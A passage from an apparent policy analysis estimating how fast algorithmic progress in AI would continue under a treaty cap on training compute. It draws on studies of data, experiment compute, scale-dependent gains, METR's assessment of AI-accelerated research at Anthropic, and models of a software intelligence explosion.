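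### Better data counts as progress

Better data lowers the compute needed for a given capability, so it is part of r. Patel and Han tried to measure data's share. For each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, they collected a published training recipe and a public dataset. They then trained small models on combinations of these and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data improved efficiency 12-fold over the oldest, and the newest recipe improved it 3.7-fold over the oldest. Together, data and recipes improved efficiency 1.57-fold, or 0.20 OOMs, a year.

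All of this happened at a fixed and very small training budget, so a cap on training compute would not have prevented it. The experiment probably understates the rate for modern systems, because it left out post-training, synthetic data and anything that helps only large models. But small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully chosen data, which would bias the estimate upward.

It is less clear how long data can keep improving. As Patel and Han point out, most of their datasets are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve. Forethought expects progress to slow, but not stop, once training data reach the level of the best human experts, because developers will then have to create better examples instead of collecting them. It thinks the slowdown may be small.

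Under a low cap, these limits may take longer to appear. A 10^24 run needs about 0.5% of the effective stock, so its developer can be much choosier about data than a frontier developer can. Synthetic data also work best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Programming is one of the skills that matter most for hacking and AI research.

### Testing new methods

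Restricting experiments could slow progress because methods often behave differently in large models, and researchers can't find out which ideas work at that scale if nobody may train such models. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other methods fail in small models but work in large ones. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

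A developer under a cap only needs methods that work below it, and can test them at full scale. Whether restricting experiments would slow progress therefore depends on how much compute it takes to find those methods.

Barnett (2025) collected the best evidence on whether restricting experiments would slow progress in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced each one. Nine needed almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. He concluded that about half of the 36 would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips.

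The figures in his appendix also allow a count for other limits:

| Limit on total FLOP for the experiments | Innovations within the limit | Example of an innovation above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 of 36 | removing duplicate lines from web text |
| 10^22 | 24 of 36 | training models to fill in missing passages |
| 10^23 | 29 of 36 | the Chinchilla scaling laws |
| 10^24 | 36 of 36 | none |

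A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have blocked none of the innovations, even if it had applied to all the experiments in a paper combined. The innovation that used the most compute took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP.

If all 36 innovations were equally valuable, blocking half of them would have halved r. But the transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, so even the 10^21 limit would have allowed it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with 72% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct for 2012 to 2023, measured in orders of magnitude. Even if the blocked half accounted for all the other gains, r would have fallen by only 28%, from 0.48 to 0.35. The largest identifiable loss would have been the Chinchilla scaling laws, which corrected how developers balance model size against the amount of training text and account for about 16% of the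 reconstructed gains.

A cap on single runs also restricts research much less than a limit on total experimental compute would. The MIRI agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Running all year at 40% of peak speed, these chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. No single run could legally exceed 10^22 FLOP without approval, but the yearly total would be larger than the experimental compute behind 35 of the 36 innovations. Some methods for coordinating thousands of chips would be harder to develop on so few, though developers have less use for these methods when training runs are small.

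Barnett's figures omit failed experiments, the earlier work each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale, so developing the innovations took more compute than the figures show. They also exclude post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with less compute would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones earlier, which suggests they needed less compute than they used.

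The compute used for experiments has also grown, by a factor of 2.53 a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. If the trend continues, the median innovation will use 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks a limit at that level might then slow progress. Part of this growth probably reflects larger research budgets rather than greater need.

### Gains that grow with scale

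A cap could also slow progress by stopping training runs from growing. Some innovations save a larger share of compute in bigger runs, so their benefits increase as developers scale up, even if nobody invents anything new.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this with small language models. They first changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

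Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. The trend among notable models had reached that level of compute by 2023, although the largest runs that year used far more. Multiplying by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for the other improvements gives a total of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 0.32 OOMs a year.

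The gains were far smaller in small runs. At around 10^15 FLOP, the innovations the team tested gave only the 7.9-fold gain. At 10^16 FLOP, total progress over the period might have been 20-fold, or about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies these findings to a world where compute stops growing. It uses the first version of the study, which had higher totals than the revised one. From 2017 to 2025, as training runs grew, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, which lowers r from 0.52 to 0.28. Almost all the remaining progress came from the switch to the transformer, so in most years progress would have been much slower still. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that governments would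 have less need to restrict research.

But it also gives a reason why r might be higher than this calculation suggests. Different improvements may become available at different scales, so progress at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence about progress at 10^24. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two other studies that found larger gains, which grow with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. A 10^24 FLOP cap would leave both gains available.

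Another weakness is that the conclusions extend to about 10^23 FLOP, while the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17, as Epoch AI notes. Epoch AI adds that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explain more easily than gains from scale.

The catch-up rates in the previous section are also hard to reconcile with a large slowdown. They come from models that reached the same score with less and less compute, so growth in the size of training runs can't have produced the gains directly. Larger runs may have contributed indirectly, as Byrnes suggests, by producing better teachers for distillation. Under a cap, nobody could legally train larger teachers. Small models could keep learning from existing teachers, but catch-up would slow once they had learned most of what those teachers could offer. Nobody has measured how long that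 would take.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Governments could go further and limit the total compute available for research. How much this would slow progress depends on whether researchers can make up for running fewer experiments by thinking harder and designing better ones.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how well researchers can replace compute, using the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It examines how much research compute each company used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in compute per employee when relative wages rise by 1%. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and more or better researchers can largely replace lost compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements,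 and a shortage of compute holds research back however many researchers there are.

Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, so the two are strong substitutes. Their second model assumes that experiments have to get bigger as frontier models do, so it counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford. It gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

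The data are too limited to show which model is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The two economists had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Later theoretical work hasn't resolved the question either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as one of several possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it to future research.

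If large experiments are the bottleneck, as in the second model, a cap on single training runs could speed up the search for methods that work below it, provided the cap doesn't limit total research compute. Suppose a company has 10^26 FLOP a year for research. If frontier models also take 10^26 FLOP to train, the company can run one full-size experiment a year. If a cap limits everyone's training runs to 10^24 FLOP, the company can run 100.

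To see how much a limit on total research compute might do, take a model from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of algorithms and E is experimental compute. β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how strongly progress responds to extra experiments. The equation leaves out labour, so it describes what would happen if compute were the only bottleneck.

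Suppose progress has been steady while E grew 4.1-fold a year, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for the training compute of notable models. If E then stops growing, average progress over the next T years falls to this fraction of its old rate:

ln(1 + x) / x, where x = λ × ln(4.1) × T

The table gives the result for two years, using two illustrative values of λ. The second row assumes that companies stop large training runs and use the chips for experiments instead. This would quadruple E at the one-to-three ratio of research to training that Whitfill and Wu assume.

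| Experimental compute after the cap | Average r, as a share of the old rate (λ = 0.5) | Average r, as a share of the old rate (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| stops growing | 62% | 47% |
| quadruples, then stops growing | 95% | 89% |
| falls tenfold, then stops growing | 26% | 9% |

Under a cap on single runs, progress would probably be closest to the second row at first, because chips that can no longer train a giant model can still run thousands of small experiments. The large reductions in the last row would require a separate limit on total research compute. Even that limit would slow progress less than the table shows if Whitfill and Wu's first model is right and labour can replace compute.

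### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's agreement would also restrict research directly, rather than relying on a cap to slow it. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think they are necessary here.

They give three reasons. If compute requirements keep falling threefold a year, consumer computers could eventually train dangerous systems, and monitoring those computers would be difficult and wrong. Progress can also jump suddenly, with little warning that the agreement is about to fail. And someone might develop an approach to AI that needs far less compute than today's neural networks, in which case a cap designed around current methods would offer little protection.

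Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. MIRI thinks this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Inspectors could also treat an unfamiliar method in a monitored training run as evidence of illegal work.

A ban that worked would lower r more reliably than a cap, because it would apply to small experiments as well as large ones. It would also reduce the gain from the extra experiments that a cap makes possible. But we have no past case from which to estimate how much it would lower r. Some of the most productive work would be hard to police, since choosing better training data looks much like ordinary data processing, and many of the innovations in Barnett's list needed only a few chips. People who broke the ban would keep their results secret, so measured progress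 could fall faster than actual progress.

Without a ban, a cap might even raise r. Developers can now improve a model by buying more compute or by finding better methods. A cap would leave only better methods, so more money and talent would go into finding them. Barnett expects that strict limits could shift research towards innovations that take less compute to develop and are more useful for small systems, and these are the innovations that make a cap obsolete.

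### How far to adjust r

The effects differ in size and in how much anyone can know about them before a cap begins. The table assumes a cap of 10^24 FLOP on single training runs and no further restrictions unless stated.

| Mechanism | Effect on r | Confidence before the cap begins |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of text | almost none | high, because it follows from simple arithmetic |
| Limits to better data | lower, probably later on | low |
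| Loss of large experiments | little or none until about 2028 | moderate, from pretraining evidence only |
| End of growth in training runs | possibly halved | low, because it depends on extrapolation from tiny models |
| No larger teacher models | lower catch-up rate after a delay | low, with no measurements |
| Tenfold cut in total research compute | down by between three quarters and nine tenths, if compute is the bottleneck | low, because estimates of σ conflict |
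| Ban on research | lower if governments can enforce it | very low, with no precedent to measure |
| More effort on efficiency | higher | low, though the incentive is clear |

On this evidence, a planner could reasonably use a somewhat lower central estimate of r for the period after the cap takes effect. Halving r from Epoch AI's best guess of 1.0 OOM a year would be optimistic for a cap without other restrictions. It would also be wrong to apply the reduction to the part of the margin period before the cap takes effect. Suppose the treaty takes effect after one year and the cap then has to last two more. If r is 1.0 OOM in the first year and 0.5 in each of the next two, the margin is 2.0 OOMs. Using 0.5 for all three years would give a margin of 1.5 OOMs, and the cap would be about three times too high by the end.

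The case for lowering the fast end of the range is much weaker. The slowdowns that seem most plausible come from an end to growth in scale or from a lack of better teacher models, and neither would prevent researchers from discovering, with little compute, a method that works well in small training runs. The experiments that produced the transformer used less than a hundredth of the 10^22 FLOP that MIRI would allow in a single run without approval.

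## Could AI-automated research speed progress up?

The slowdowns in the previous section all come from giving human researchers less data or compute. AI systems that do research themselves could push r the other way. Better algorithms would yield more AI research labour from the same chips, and that labour would find still better algorithms, creating a software feedback loop. Internal figures from OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in 2026 may show this loop at work, though both sets have more ordinary explanations.

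### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models as a possible basis for shared safety limits. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. After pretraining, each was tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of the models' training data. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next, so a better predictor has a lower loss.

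The evaluation group METR fitted two joined straight lines to the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose by 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR's range is about four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

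None of these ratios can be applied directly to r, because loss falls with more compute as well as with better algorithms. A simple scaling law shows why:

L = L_min + a / (A × C)^γ

L_min is the loss that no model can get below, C is training compute, A is how efficiently the algorithms use it, and a and γ are constants. A and C affect the loss only through their product, A × C, the effective compute, so we can't tell from the loss alone which of the two has grown.

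The law also makes the break more surprising. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by less than the one before as loss approaches its minimum, so Cotra and Denain would have expected a slowdown. If the law still holds, effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, must have grown more than seven times as fast after the break as before it. If it had been growing threefold a year, or 0.48 OOMs, the new rate would be at least 3.4 OOMs, about 2,600-fold a year. It is hard to believe that better algorithms alone caused such rapid growth, or that it could continue for long.

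In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter gw offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model called Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining fixed, the company could apply those two years of ordinary human research and use the chips it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation and that METR should have discussed it.

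The loss trend fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. If a backlog caused the jump, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the slope before or after the break. Loss fell by roughly 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before the break and by 0.09 in the seven months after it, an average of about 0.04 a year. This is twice the earlier slope and still includes any gains from extra compute.

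Part of the break may also be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch would have hidden some earlier progress and made the first line too flat. OpenAI also admits that the test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole graph is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

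Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), shows a weaker version of the same pattern. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the curves are not directly comparable. Still, if much of OpenAI's break came from a backlog, one would expect a smaller break at a company that had not stalled.

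### Why other measures show no break

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a change in trend in February 2026, although METR would have expected one if loss even partly reflects intelligence. METR builds its index from tests of public models on work relevant to AI research, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

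On 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work through a problem. Both indexes let models write at any length, so better reasoning can raise the scores even when loss barely changes. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from reasoning before 2026 and more from pretraining afterwards, the scores could have risen steadily throughout. METR published this as a rough research note with less review than its reports, and calls it only a possible explanation.

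Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that the reasoning model o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o only 127, even though their pretraining loss was about the same. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers, accounts for much of the difference. Pretraining loss therefore did not reflect most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025, and the sudden improvement in loss in 2026 may overstate how much overall progress sped up.

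Capability is what matters for a cap, so the smooth indexes are somewhat reassuring. But they track the best models available without adjusting for the compute used to train them. The indexes would look the same if a company had been getting the same yearly gain in capability from less and less extra compute.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been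 surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. On that index, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that earlier Anthropic scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

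According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organisations uncertain. The 80% figure is the hardest to assess because it depends on a judgement about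 what would have happened without AI.

Anthropic's statements are close to METR's estimate. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

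Figures for individual productivity are higher, but they are weaker evidence about r. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's *Notes*, a collection of rough research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold figure implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted an earlier suggestion of a fourfold gain, which it took to mean that staff would have to work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress, because they also wait for experiments.

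### Did AI cause the speed-up?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) argues that METR may have measured the effect of reasoning training. On the Epoch index, frontier progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but the speed-up was at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up only in late 2025.

Each company's pace of progress doubled only once, at a different time. If AI assistance had added a further doubling to the one from reasoning training, one might expect the frontier to be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credits AI coding agents with the earlier doubling, because agents were not good enough then, so nostalgebraist asks why anyone should credit them with the later one.

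Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports part of this argument. It found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, which is unlike the tasks developers had been using for reinforcement learning. But several things changed within the same few months, including how much compute models used when answering, so even the 2024 speed-up has no single clear cause.

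A larger model may also explain some of the Anthropic result. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found a good fit with a one-off jump when Mythos, a new and larger family of models, arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. This is consistent with METR's argument against a jump with no change in pace.

The cause of the speedup matters more for forecasting r than for estimating its current value. If reasoning training doubled the pace once, r is higher than it was, but there is no particular reason to expect it to keep rising. Those gains could also run out under a cap, since reinforcement learning uses training compute and would count towards the limit. If AI assistance is the cause, each new model could raise r again.

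### From capability growth to r

Doubling the speed of capability growth would more than double r, because only part of the growth comes from algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes the split from the *Rosetta Stone* study of combined benchmarks, in which better software added 0.30 units of capability a year and extra compute added 0.27. Suppose total growth rises from 0.57 to 0.57 × m, while compute goes on adding 0.27. Software then has to supply the rest:

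software's contribution = 0.57 × m − 0.27

With m at 1.9, the new contribution is 0.81, or 2.7 times the old one. The table starts from the study's estimate that r is 0.78 OOMs a year for the most capable models.

| Speed-up in capability growth (m) | Source of the figure | Rise in algorithmic progress | Implied r (OOMs per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | METR, lowest alternative analysis | 1.2× | 0.9 |
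| 1.4 | METR, all developers | 1.8× | 1.4 |
| 1.63 | dprkay, after a jump | 2.2× | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | METR, main analysis | 2.7× | 2.1 |
| 2.8 | METR, top of the 95% interval | 4.4× | 3.4 |

This conversion is rough because it applies an industry-wide split to one company and assumes that the value of extra compute has not changed. If Anthropic's compute contributed more after October 2025 than before, r rose by less. Still, even without assuming further acceleration, the values in the middle of the table are at or above 1.7 OOMs a year, the top of the range Epoch AI gave in February 2026.

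### When does the feedback loop sustain itself?

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research differ by years. In February 2026, Kwa used a simplified version of a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to predict in METR's *Notes* that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. That group and some other experts expect nearly full automation sooner, within the next few years, according to Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI. In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examined what it would take for progress to keep accelerating before automation is complete, with no growth in chips or human staff. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

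The model starts from an equation for the level of AI technology, A:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

This equation has the same form as the one for experimental compute in the previous section, but uses total research output, R, instead of experimental compute. δ is a constant. λ is at most one and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β again reflects that new ideas become harder to find.

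Research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them and AI can do some. Better technology helps in two ways:

capability: α = 1 − A^(−μ)

efficiency: ν = c × A^η

Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency, ν, is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. Multiplying efficiency by the fixed stock of chips gives X, the supply of AI labour. The constants μ and η determine how strongly capability and efficiency respond to better technology.

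The tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. σ, which lies between zero and one, measures how far it can. (In Whitfill and Wu's work, σ described substitution between researchers and compute. Here it describes substitution between tasks.)

Research output then has two upper limits. It can't exceed L + X, the combined labour of people and AI. Nor can it exceed

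L / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

which is what the L human researchers could achieve if AI labour were unlimited but people still had to do the tasks that AI can't. When A rises by 1%, the first limit eventually rises by η% and the second by μ / (1 − σ)%. The slower of the two ends up controlling research. Since the growth rate of A is δ × R^λ × A^(−β), it keeps increasing only if research output grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of ideas. That gives two conditions:

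efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

An explosion requires both efficiency returns and capability returns to exceed one. If only efficiency returns do, AI becomes extremely productive at the tasks it can do, but progress depends more and more on people, who are too slow at the rest. If only capability returns do, AI can do almost everything, but there are too few chips to run enough AI researchers to cover so many tasks.

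### Are the returns high enough?

Nobody can measure η, μ or β separately, because technology has no natural unit. But if research and technology have grown steadily for some years, the returns reduce to ratios of observable growth rates. Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

For the numerator, Tadepalli pools four estimates. Half the weight goes to the 3.2-fold yearly fall in inference compute from *The Price of Progress*, because the relevant quantity is how many AI researchers the chips can run. One sixth goes to each of the other three: the 2024 pretraining baseline, a similar estimate for image recognition, and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' historical gains that did not depend on scale. The pooled rate is 2.5-fold a year (0.40 OOMs, or 0.92 in natural logarithms), and the range used is 0.18 to 0.88 OOMs.

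The denominator is the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, about 0.86 a year in log terms, or 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency returns are therefore 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, and the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the central value, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient whenever cumulative research input doubles, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep the pace from falling.

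Modest changes to the inputs can move the result across the threshold. The fourth source, at 0.09 a year, is far below the others, and dropping it would raise the returns to 1.26. Under the square-root rule mentioned earlier, Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold yearly progress in training would mean 3.2-fold progress in inference and returns of 1.34. But researchers also had increasing compute for experiments during these years, and counting it as a research input raises the denominator to about 1.15 and lowers the returns to 0.80.

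Capability is harder to measure because no one has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithms and the rest to compute. These estimates give capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is the likelier bottleneck.

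To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew six inputs at random 200,000 times. The capability and efficiency returns both exceeded one in 49% of draws. Only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. The paper states that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The draws came from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, which is noisy and describes past AI development.

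Efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing its true rate would remove 45% of the variance in whether a draw led to an explosion, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Anyone setting a margin therefore can't treat fast progress and acceleration as independent risks, because progress is most likely to accelerate in the futures where algorithms already improve fastest.

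### What different returns would mean for r

Most other studies use a single return to software research. They treat all research labour as interchangeable and model what would happen once AI had taken over all of the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) put the return between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) based their estimate on computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) used computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for language models and computer vision.

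For a cap that lasts only a few years, being just above or just below one makes little difference. What matters is how quickly the yearly rate changes. If AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed and no work is duplicated, the model implies that

growth rate of efficiency ∝ S^(1 − 1/ρ)

where S is the efficiency gained so far and ρ is the return. The last column of the table uses this to show how the yearly rate changes after efficiency has improved tenfold. The estimates of ρ come from Tadepalli's comparison.

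| Estimate | Basis | Return (ρ) | Range | Yearly rate after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.6× |
| Tadepalli, efficiency only | mainly inference prices | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.2× |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.5× |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.6× |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.0× |
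| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4 | 1.0–5.6× |

At a return of 1.07, progress would speed up by only about a sixth for each order of magnitude gained, which is small compared with the existing uncertainty about r. At 1.89, the pace of progress would triple. The only estimate drawn from language models has the highest central value in the table, so the chess results should not reassure a planner much. However, all the estimates come from years when both computing power and staff were growing. If the extra compute produced some of the progress, the true returns to research labour are lower. Duplicated work would also shrink every change in the last column, whether a speed-up or a slowdown.

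### What would survive under a cap

A cap on training compute would stop the largest training runs and some experiments, but existing models could still do research on permitted chips. Companies could even run more copies of these models, because chips that had been training giant models would be free for inference.

To estimate how much this could raise r, suppose the cap froze AI capability, so that AI could do no more kinds of research task than on the day the cap took effect. The upper limit on research output given above would then be fixed. The table shows how much unlimited AI labour could multiply the output of an unassisted human workforce, first if tasks can't substitute for each other at all and then at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61.

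| Share of research tasks AI can do | Maximum output, σ = 0 | Maximum output, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4× | 2.5× |
| 50% | 2× | 6× |
| 80% | 5× | 62× |
| 90% | 10× | 370× |

The real gains would be smaller because inference compute is limited, companies already have part of the benefit, and researchers would still need experiments, though how much experiments limit progress is disputed. But the table shows that timing matters. A cap introduced when AI can do 30% of the work leaves a modest boost in place. If governments wait until AI can do 90%, companies may already have enough AI researchers to make the cap obsolete. With capability frozen, the boost would not compound, and r would eventually fall as ideas became harder to find, but that could take longer than the margin period.

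AI capability would probably keep improving under the cap. The MIRI agreement would let developers use up to 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further, and better algorithms would keep improving new models trained below the cap. If the best existing AI system for doing research took 100 times as much compute to train as the cap allows, models trained under the cap would need 2 OOMs of algorithmic progress to match it, which would take two years at 1.0 OOM a year. After that, they could begin to extend what AI can do, and the full feedback loop would restart about when a two-year margin runs out.

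A ban on algorithmic research would also be harder to enforce if AI models did the research. MIRI's plan for enforcing such a ban relies partly on few people having the necessary skills. A company that used thousands of copies of a model would need far fewer of those people, and the model's work might look like any other heavy use of permitted chips. Inspectors would need some way to see what the models were working on.

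In Tadepalli's model, cutting efficiency returns by about 6% from the central estimate would bring them down to one, which is low enough to prevent an explosion. But progress would still continue steadily at whatever rate it had reached, so the safety margin would have to cover that rate for every year of the margin period.

The model's omissions could matter more than the returns it estimates. It leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop, and this makes an explosion look too likely. It also leaves out fully automated research, and it treats an AI system with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue as only a more efficient worker, although other forecasters expect such judgement to drive much of the acceleration. These last two omissions could make an explosion look too unlikely. Tadepalli also combines growth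 rates from different periods and assumes that η, μ and β stay constant as technology improves.

A planner can raise the fast end of the range for r without settling whether an explosion is possible. Measurements at one company already give some support to a rate of about 2 OOMs a year, which would cut the compute needed for a dangerous system a hundredfold in a year. The case for using the higher rate is clearest for the one or two years between when a cap is chosen and when it takes effect, because companies can still train larger models, run large experiments and automate their research without limits during that time.

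## How does an uncertain yearly rate add up over several years?

The formula M = r × T needs a single value of r, but the evidence gives only a wide range. To know how likely a margin is to last, a planner needs a distribution of total progress, meaning the possible totals over the margin period and the chance of each. Yearly gains multiply when expressed as factors and add when expressed in OOMs. The total G after T years is therefore

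G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

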